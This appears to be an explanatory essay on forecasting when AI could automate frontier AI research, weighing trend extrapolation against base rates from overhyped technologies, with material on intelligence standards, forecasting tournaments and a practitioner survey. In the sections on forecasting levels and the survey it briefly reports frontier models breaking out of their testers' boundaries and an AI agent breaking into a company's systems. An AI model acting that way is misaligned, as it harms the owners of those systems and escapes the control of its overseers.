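# Forecasting AI for national security: capability trends versus the record of overhyped technologies

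## The two methods and the question they are asked

Technology forecasting for national security means judging when a new technology will work, who will use it and how it will change the dangers a country faces. Governments rely on these forecasts because their decisions about ships, satellites and export rules bind them for years. Artificial intelligence is harder to forecast than most technologies because private companies build the most capable systems and replace them every few months.

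Analysts who forecast AI mostly use two methods. One is trend extrapolation, fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. For AI, these measurements include the computing power used to train a model and the length of the tasks a model can finish. The other method starts from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. The cases the analyst judges comparable are called the reference class. To forecast whether a promised weapon will arrive on schedule, an analyst might count how many earlier weapons of the same kind did.

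The two methods often give very different answers about AI. One example is the question of whether AI able to do all the work of a frontier AI research team will exist by the end of 2030. Such a team designs, trains and tests the most capable models at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. AI that could do all this work could speed up its own improvement and that of every military or intelligence tool that depends on better models. Theft is also a risk. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and maybe the finished model (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project).

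### The inside view and the outside view

A textbook project shows both methods at work on a simpler problem. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team that was writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education in the 1970s. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

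Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Until then, Fox had shared the group's optimism without connecting it to what he knew of the other teams. The book took eight more years. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

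The team had extrapolated from how long the first chapters had taken and how many remained. Fox supplied a base rate from a reference class of teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Kahneman thinks the team's estimate went wrong because the early chapters were easier than the later ones, enthusiasm was at its peak, and nobody had allowed for divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. He also calls the near-perfect accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, but asking how similar teams did is still useful, because a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and sometimes shows that the team's own estimate is far off.

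Kahneman and Amos Tversky had set out the distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a paper for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. They described an "internal approach", which works from the parts of the problem at hand, and an "external approach", which treats the problem as one of many. These were later called the inside view and the outside view. The inside view tends toward optimism because mishaps that are each unlikely can together be likely. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent mishaps at 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

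A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in five steps: choose a reference class, find how its outcomes are distributed, make an intuitive estimate for the case, judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, and move the estimate toward the class average, moving it further if they have predicted poorly. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of that type average 4,000. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time, which gives a predictive accuracy of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. An editor with no predictive skill should forecast 4,000 for every book of that type. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

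An AI trend that has held across many models and several years is itself a historical record, and how often such trends continue for four more years is a base-rate question. The textbook division, which puts trend extrapolation under the inside view and base rates under the outside view, therefore fits AI less well. *Inside outside view*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, points to an early use of the terms in a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, and adds that "outside view" has since come to cover more than reference classes. The narrow sense is the useful one here, in which an outside view is an estimate from a class of similar past cases.

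### Three levels of the question

A company could own an AI that does all its research and no army might touch it for years. For a security analyst the question therefore has three levels:

1. The capability exists.
2. A military or intelligence service uses it in regular work.
3. That use changes a security outcome, such as who wins a battle or whether a warning arrives in time.

Trends bear mostly on level one. Computing power, the efficiency of training methods and task length are measurements of models and the companies that build them. They don't measure how long a defense ministry takes to clear software for classified networks. Most historical base rates come from levels two and three. When historians call a military technology late or overhyped, they usually mean that forces were slow to adopt it or that it failed to change how wars went. Adoption is slow because diffusion (the spread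 of a working technology into actual use) often takes far longer than invention. Some base rates do concern level one, such as the record of earlier predictions that machines would soon match human intellect.

Suppose an analyst gives the capability a 70 percent chance of existing by the end of 2030. If it exists, the analyst sees a 40 percent chance that some service uses it by then, and if a service uses it, a 30 percent chance that this changes an outcome before the deadline. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 8.4 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how two analysts with the same beliefs could appear to disagree. One might write that AI will probably automate AI research by 2030, and the other that automated AI research will almost certainly not decide a conflict by then.

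The later levels are probably slow. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The respondents saw workforce skills, data systems and procurement as tighter limits on military AI than the technology itself. But the chain of three levels is only one route to a security outcome. Weaker AI can also change outcomes, and an AI can do damage that no service intended. The paper recounts that in July and August 2026 several frontier models broke out of the boundaries their testers had set and acted against real computer systems. An analyst who considered level three only after seeing level two would have missed those incidents.

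### How the wording changes the answer

Even at level one, forecasters who appear to disagree are often forecasting different events. Two definitions show how far apart the events can be.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) first defined this as an AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, and that a company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5 percent of its computing budget. By November 2026 the group was using a looser test, which Lifland and colleagues describe as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This test sets no fixed multiples for speed or copies, so an AI with better judgment than any human, but only a few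 times faster, might pass it and fail the older one. Because the test compares automated researchers with humans who have no AI, it also leaves open whether humans would still add something by working alongside the AI.

IST's survey asked about an "AGI-like system". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined the AGI-like system as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. This is far broader than AI research, since it also covers diplomacy, chemistry and every other field. It is less demanding in some respects, because the definition does not specify which humans set the level, include any requirement on speed or cost, or provide a test for settling disputes.

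An AI could reach either milestone without reaching the other. One that runs a research lab superbly but misreads satellite photographs would be a superhuman AI researcher but not AGI-like. If an AI matched an ordinary professional in every field, at twice the professional's salary, it would be AGI-like, but no company would replace its best researchers with it. The AI Futures Project expects its milestone in 2027, while the median IST respondent expects an AGI-like system around 2032. Part of this five-year gap comes from the different definitions, and part comes from timing, because IST stopped collecting answers in July 2026, before the autumn's evidence on AI research came out.

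The wording of a question can greatly change how AI specialists answer it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Forecasts about AI research alone also define the event differently. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, forecasts when 99 percent of AI research and development will be automated. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60 percent or better chance that, by the end of 2028, there will be an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved.

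In the 2030 question, "exist" includes an unreleased model inside a company. "All the work" includes deciding what to study and judging whether a result means anything, as well as writing code and running experiments. The answer is yes if AI could take over every task that the team's people still do, with no loss of pace or quality, regardless of its skill in other fields. This is close to the newer definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but the question compares AI with a company's actual staff, who already use AI, rather than with the world's best researchers working without it.

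Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the 2030 question has no such condition. If an analyst gives 80 percent without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 15 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push the event past 2030, the answer falls to 0.8 × 0.85, or 68 percent. A slowdown is a real possibility. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that capabilities could soon outrun anyone's ability to control them.

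### Where AI stands, and the case for each method

As of December 2026, AI does a large share of the work in a frontier lab, but not all of it. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. The remaining weakness seems to be judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for late 2026, draws on tests in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In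 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Yet models with these flaws already speed up research a good deal. METR estimated that Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

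The case for trend extrapolation starts with recent forecasts that used it and proved too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted how much AI's "time horizon" would grow that year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes about half the time. The best model then managed about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours by early March. The measurement was rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. The AI Futures Project had a similar surprise. In August 2026 even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would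 be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the factor Lifland and colleagues now derive from METR's estimates.

The 2030 deadline also leaves room for much slower progress. One of the simplest projections by Lifland and colleagues assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, about 14 months after their November post. The end of 2030 is about 50 months after the post, so progress at little more than a quarter of the projected pace would still meet the deadline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though the 2030 question does not depend on that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that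 AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosive feedback loop will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop down.

The extrapolator must use judgment to link the curve to the event. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. The choice of curve also matters. According to METR's February note, a single setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls whether each doubling comes faster than the last, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The 2030 question is wide open if the date is 2028 but nearly settled if it is 2049.

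The case for base rates begins with the finding that people who know a project well are reliably too sure of their forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges they were 98 percent certain contained the true value. The value typically fell outside the range more than 25 percent of the time, instead of about 2 percent. One cause is that experts tacitly assume normal conditions and leave out war, depression or sabotage, which security analysts have to consider. Weather forecasters avoided this overconfidence, apparently because they see similar patterns repeatedly and soon learn what followed. AI forecasters get new measurements every few months, which gives them some of that advantage in predicting the next model's test scores but none in predicting the complete automation of a research team, which has never happened.

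Kahneman and Tversky had an answer to the natural objection that AI is exceptional and the record of other technologies therefore does not apply. A fallible forecaster who insists on identifying exceptional cases will also mistake many ordinary ones for exceptions, and in most situations those errors do more harm than the occasional success does good. Advocates of past technologies could also list features that set theirs apart, and the reference class includes the technologies they were wrong about.

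A harder objection is that no good reference class exists. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions are essentially unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia, and the 2030 question looks like one of these. But they also noticed that changing the units can make different cases comparable. The costs of two unrelated development projects have little in common, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets can be compared. The same approach works with dates. Although no machine has taken over a whole field of research before, many technologies have had backers who named a year for their arrival, and an analyst can count how many arrived by then.

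## Why security analysts often start from history

Many security analysts would make that count before looking at any measurement of AI, partly because of the rules they write under. Analysts in the American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. Before the directive existed, the agencies had failed in opposite ways. They missed the plot behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a year later they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress passed a law that created ODNI and made it responsible for the quality of finished intelligence, and ODNI issued the directive in 2007. The director last approved it in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website.

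Several provisions of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) make a forecast from a new trend harder to write than one from precedent, though the document does not require a base rate. Analysts must describe the motives and possible biases of their sources. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption is wrong. A forecast that extrapolates a trend depends entirely on the assumption that the trend will continue. Analysts must also explain how a new judgment differs from what their agency published before, while a recurring report that changes nothing needs no such explanation.

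ODNI also warns analysts against letting earlier judgments unduly constrain them when new developments call for a change, and against avoiding difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. They should set out alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have large effects. They must also use a fixed vocabulary for probability, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20 percent and "almost no chance" 1 to 5 percent. In the earlier illustration, the 70 percent chance that the capability exists by the end of 2030 would be "likely", and the 8.4 percent chance that it changes a security outcome by then would be "very unlikely".

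Analysts also learn structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step exercises for exposing weak reasoning. In a key assumptions check, a team lists everything its judgment depends on and challenges each item. In an analysis of competing hypotheses, the team lays out rival explanations in a grid and looks for evidence against each one. A team that ran the assumptions check on a projection of AI progress would soon ask about the supply of chips and whether test scores reflect performance on real work. Base rates may appeal to analysts partly because they provide a number to replace the projection, while these exercises only raise doubts about it.

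Another reason is experience, since people who have worked around defense procurement have seen many promised systems arrive late or not at all. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a "valley of death" between a promising prototype and a capability that forces can use, and write that the Pentagon has faced some version of it with nearly every major technology wave for decades, from cloud computing to drone swarms. Several of the practitioners they surveyed distrusted AI companies in particular. One complained that the companies say everything is possible while "their models fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Others wrote that the government lacks both the technical staff and the test facilities to check vendors' claims. Officials who cannot test a product can still look at how often similar promises came true.

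The record of overhyped technologies is a good reason to discount an AI company's sales pitch, but a weaker reason to discount measurements by outside evaluators such as METR. However, these evaluators also depend on the companies for access.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

Some evidence that base rates improve forecasts came from a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' research arm. A 2011 National Academy of Sciences report on intelligence analysis had stressed the need to keep score of analysts' probability forecasts. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that IARPA responded by having five university groups compete at forecasting. Their group, the Good Judgment Project, beat the others two years in a row.

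The project rated its forecasters with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 percent chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst score, and someone who always answers 50 percent to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of training experiments from the project. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to take either no course or a course of less than an hour on base rates, averaging independent estimates, updating on new evidence and common biases. The volunteers then chose which questions to forecast from 100 to 150 a year that American intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test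 an intercontinental missile by a given date. Trained forecasters scored 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent better than untrained ones in the four years.

This gain is modest but takes little effort. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report scores from the midpoint of each question in the second year, where lower is better. Among people working alone, the untrained averaged 0.39 and the trained 0.36. Untrained people in teams averaged 0.32, and the "superforecasters", teams drawn from the top 2 percent of the previous year, averaged 0.19. Working in teams and selecting people who were already good at forecasting made more difference than training did.

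Chang and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of its ten principles they had used in a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes, also called reference classes, had a statistically significant association with better accuracy. Lessons in political science showed no such association. Since the forecasters chose when to mark a principle, the more careful ones may have done so more often.

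The experiments also did not test base rates against trends, because the course that taught base rates taught people to extrapolate too. Both papers by Mellers's group show this, and the 2015 paper describes advice to identify persistent trends and extend them. In the first year, the project also tested a second course, on building scenarios and questioning assumptions, which resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave. Chang and colleagues found that it helped about as much as the base-rate course. Mellers and colleagues, using a larger sample from the same year, found the base-rate course somewhat better.

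### How far the result carries to a new technology

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. The period from early December 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 1,490 days, nearly fifteen times the average. Most governments survive and most treaties stand over three months, so a forecaster who looks up how often such things change will usually lean toward no change and usually be right. Trends have more time to add up over four years. A quantity that doubles every six months grows by about half in 102 days but nearly 300-fold in 1,490. A trend also has more time to break over the longer period, and the tournament could not measure how often that happens.

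Research on longer-range forecasts is scarcer. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a useful exception. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who also worked on the Good Judgment Project, asked specialists and generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be scored in 2022.

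The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but had no edge on borders. In randomly chosen pairs of one country that went nuclear and one that did not, the specialists' 25-year forecasts had rated the first as more likely to do so about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the generalists. Knowledge of the case can therefore improve a forecast even over decades, at least in some fields. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects in which change is rare, and they concede that nobody needed to be a genius to see that Pakistan was a greater risk than Ireland. Their samples were also small. The 2030 question about AI concerns a fast-moving subject and asks for a date, so skill at ranking countries by risk is of limited help.

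Tetlock's earlier work gives the base-rate side better support. When he studied shorter forecasts of leaders losing office, policy changes and economic indicators, experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates. Those events recur often enough to count, but forecasters do not agree on what to count when predicting the effects of advanced AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought specialists and superforecasters together to debate threats to humanity, including AI. The specialists were more pessimistic about AI's long-run dangers, and after four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much. A good record on three-month questions evidently does not settle such a dispute.

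The tournament results are a good reason to start with a base rate before making any other estimate, but they provide little evidence about how far an analyst should move from that rate when several years of measurements conflict with it.

### Threats that analysts inflated, and one they missed

Some of the best-known intelligence failures were projections. In 1955 Western observers watched Soviet heavy bombers fly over Moscow, and American analysts soon projected that the Soviet Union would have several hundred by about 1960. Photographs from U-2 spy planes revealed far fewer, and concern about a "bomber gap" gave way to concern about a "missile gap." In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, it estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers.

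In both cases analysts projected what Soviet factories might produce, with very little evidence of what the factories were producing or what Soviet leaders wanted. AI forecasters have better evidence in one respect, because they can measure many of the models whose progress they project. But they too have little evidence about unreleased models and the plans of foreign governments.

Later warnings about computer attacks followed a similar course. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Over the next decade the United States suffered extensive digital espionage and extortion, but no attack of that kind.

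*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) suggests why such warnings are common. Friedman collected 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defense colleges in North America and Europe. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. Their average Brier score on those statements would be about 0.69 (0.58 × 0.02 + 0.42 × 1.62), worse than the 0.5 they would have earned by answering 50 percent every time. The officials were especially prone to false positives, putting too much faith in statements that turned out to be untrue. Friedman thinks this tendency may help explain both inflated threats and exaggerated chances of change. It would affect judgments of statements such as "AI will automate AI research by 2030."

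The study measured quick intuitions in a survey, whereas many more people work on finished intelligence. Friedman cites an earlier review of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the forecasts too cautious. Another review covered 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. Overconfidence also seems correctable, since two minutes of training significantly reduced it among the officials surveyed.

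The history of nuclear weapons also includes the classic error in the other direction, predicting a weapon too late. In July 1949 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency was still repeating the old dates on September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test. Spies inside the American bomb project had given Soviet scientists the bomb's design, and the estimators did not know how much this had helped. The methods for building an automated research system could also be stolen, and an estimate of China's progress based on its own chips and laboratories could then be years too late.

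### A security scholar's case against AGI forecasts

Scholars of war have their own objections to AI forecasts, and Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology states them more bluntly than most. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) rates the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 as "approximately zero".

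Lindsay argues that AI companies profit from excitement about AGI, and that defense contractors and procurement offices profit from fear that China or Russia will get it first. He sees a precedent in the talk of catastrophic cyberwar, which drew attention away from ordinary espionage. Exponential projections such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario look scientific, he writes, but contain dubious assumptions about how one quantity relates to another. He also finds that writers on AGI contradict themselves, promising both order and chaos, or both perfect knowledge and total confusion, and he notes that any conclusion can be derived from contradictory premises.

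His deepest objection draws on the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". Military decisions depend on values and goals as well as data, and he thinks a machine that cannot commit itself to anything cannot supply those values and goals. AI can help forces observe and act, but humans still have to make the judgments in between.

These arguments differ in strength. A company's motives are a good reason to check its claims, but companies with the same motives have also sold technology that worked. The criticism of exponential curves is fair, and an analyst can examine it assumption by assumption. The point about judgment applies mostly to how armed forces would use AI, the second and third levels of the question, because a system could run experiments and train a better model without having preferences about the outcome of a war. Lindsay also defines AGI as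 a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is much more than the 2030 question requires.

"Approximately zero" is also a very confident forecast. It falls below the lowest band in ODNI's vocabulary, and the evidence against 90 percent judgments is a reason to be wary of near-zero ones as well. A long list of failed predictions would justify a low number, but hardly one this low for a period that runs to 2041. The forecast depends mostly on the philosophical claim, so people who doubt that claim have no reason to accept the number.

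Replies to such skepticism usually draw on history too. Analysts learned from Pearl Harbor, the Soviet bomb and the attacks of 2001 that unfamiliar events can still happen. In the foreword to the IST survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, cite Andy Marshall, who spent four decades studying long-term military competition. They say Marshall thought the most dangerous mistake was to misjudge how well one's own institution could adapt to a change already under way.

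This reply is stronger as advice about preparation than as a forecast. If a country would lose 20 times as much by being caught unprepared as it would spend on preparing, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of the event is above 5 percent. An analyst can therefore tell a minister to prepare for automated AI research and still call it unlikely. Past surprises do affect the forecast in one way, by showing how wide its range should be. In July 1949, the most probable date forecast for a Soviet bomb was four years away, but the first test came less than two months later.

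### What practitioners told IST

The IST survey is the best available test of the stereotype that people in national security expect AGI late or never, and its respondents do not fit it. Their median date was 2032. Of those who answered, 63 percent expected an AGI-like system by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. Eighty-seven percent of respondents had worked for the United States government, for a median of ten years.

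Some respondents, whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a "vocal minority", rejected the whole idea. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), and others accused companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. These views come from optional written comments, so we don't know what share of the sample holds them. They may also be missing from the forecasts, because the percentages cover only valid answers and anyone who thought the question meaningless could have left it blank.

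IST recruited respondents through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, a combination known as convenience and snowball sampling. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Because this was not a random sample of security practitioners, the result may not hold for the wider group, and the usual margin of error, about 7 points for the 80 percent figure, does not apply.

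If all 111 respondents answered the AGI question, about 89 of them expected an AGI-like system by 2035. The share among all 350 people invited could then be anywhere from 25 percent, if none of the other 239 agreed, to 94 percent, if all of them did. This range applies only to the people IST chose to invite.

The sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI important, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept. More than 93 percent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, supported the survey, though IST says its authors alone were responsible for the analysis. Respondents often described their colleagues as slow to see what was coming. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If they are right, the stereotype may be fairly accurate about colleagues outside the sample.

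The survey might also have produced different dates if it had run a few months earlier or later. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports from the survey's launch that it opened right after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared and closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Still, a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute who helped write the survey report told the launch audience that this group had been very difficult to reach, so even a skewed sample adds some information.

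Dozens of experienced security practitioners in the survey expect AGI within a decade, but the survey cannot establish what most practitioners think and is poor evidence about when AGI will come. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, including the AI Futures Project. Respondents who follow AI policy may well have read those forecasts. If so, an analyst who counted both the survey and the forecasts would count some of the same evidence twice.

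IST also asked people for dates but not how they arrived at them. An official who started from the history of weapons arriving late could have revised their forecast substantially after watching AI improve since 2023, and given the same date, 2032, as a colleague who had only extrapolated from a trend.

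## The record of technologies that fell short of their forecasts

An official who starts from history has plenty of failures to choose from, and AI supplied several of them.

### AI's missed deadlines

In a 1957 speech, the economist Herbert Simon presented predictions he had made with the computer scientist Allen Newell. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had written some of the first programs that proved theorems in logic, and they thought similar methods would work on harder problems. No computer beat a reigning chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years later than they had predicted. In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, in effect a forecast of AGI by 1985.

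American intelligence agencies took an early interest in automatic translation from Russian. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side, said machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. By 1966 the government had spent about $20 million on the research, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found human translators faster, cheaper and more accurate than machines. Most of the funding soon ended. The demonstration had worked because its designers picked sentences that fit the rules, but ordinary text is full of words whose meaning depends on context.

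Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field of AI. His 1973 report concluded that no part of it had had the major impact its researchers once promised. He largely blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets bigger. With ten options at each step, a three-step problem has a thousand possible sequences and a ten-step problem has ten billion. Methods that solved small test problems therefore failed on real ones. Britain ended its support for AI at all but a handful of universities. Researchers call such a collapse in funding and interest an AI winter.

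AI funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts, which saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Vendors promised similar results in medicine, finance and engineering, usually without a firm date. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. But the rules cost a lot to write and update, and the programs failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

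In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could converse, translate and reason. The project spent more than $400 million and produced working parallel computers, but its leaders had committed to special hardware and to logic programming, a style of software that few customers wanted. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special machines had little advantage left by 1992.

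Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, win money for its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA promised a vehicle that could scout without a driver, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. It spent about $1 billion on the initiative over the next decade. The vehicle could eventually follow a road near Denver at up to about 20 kilometers an hour, though shadows could confuse it, and DARPA gave up on it in the late 1980s. But in 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race that DARPA organized. DARPA's AI research also produced DART, a scheduling program that helped plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later said that DART alone had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI.

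Carmakers soon promised driverless cars for everyone. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year. The industry had spent roughly $100 billion by 2022, when Ford's partner Argo AI shut down. General Motors stopped funding its own robotaxi company in 2024 after investing more than $10 billion. The hard part was handling rare situations safely enough to remove the human driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several cities. Ford's date was about right for limited service but far too early for wide use.

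Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a Toronto audience that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His forecast was about performance, though critics often retell it as a prediction that radiologists' jobs would be gone by 2021. Software did come to match specialists at some narrow tasks, but each program typically looked for only a few conditions, and radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry legal responsibility. American hospitals still struggled to hire enough radiologists, and in 2025 they offered a record number of training places. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

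Simon and Lighthill were concerned mainly with whether machines could do the work at all. By the time of the forecasts about robotaxis and radiologists, machines could do part of the work, and the forecasts failed mostly because the machines weren't reliable enough and couldn't do the rest of the job. Labeling all of these cases "AI hype" obscures that difference, as well as the fact that several of the promised abilities did arrive, decades late.

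### Nuclear aircraft, missile shields and Future Combat Systems

The American military began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. Advocates promised a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refueling, and in the early 1950s the Air Force planned to fly a nuclear test aircraft within the decade. Engineers ran jet engines on a reactor's heat on the ground, and a modified B-36 bomber, powered by ordinary fuel, carried a working reactor on 47 flights. But a reactor with enough shielding to protect the crew was too heavy for a useful bomber. By 1961, long-range missiles and aerial refueling could also do most of what the bomber was meant to do. President Kennedy canceled the program that year, after fifteen years of work and about $1 billion in spending.

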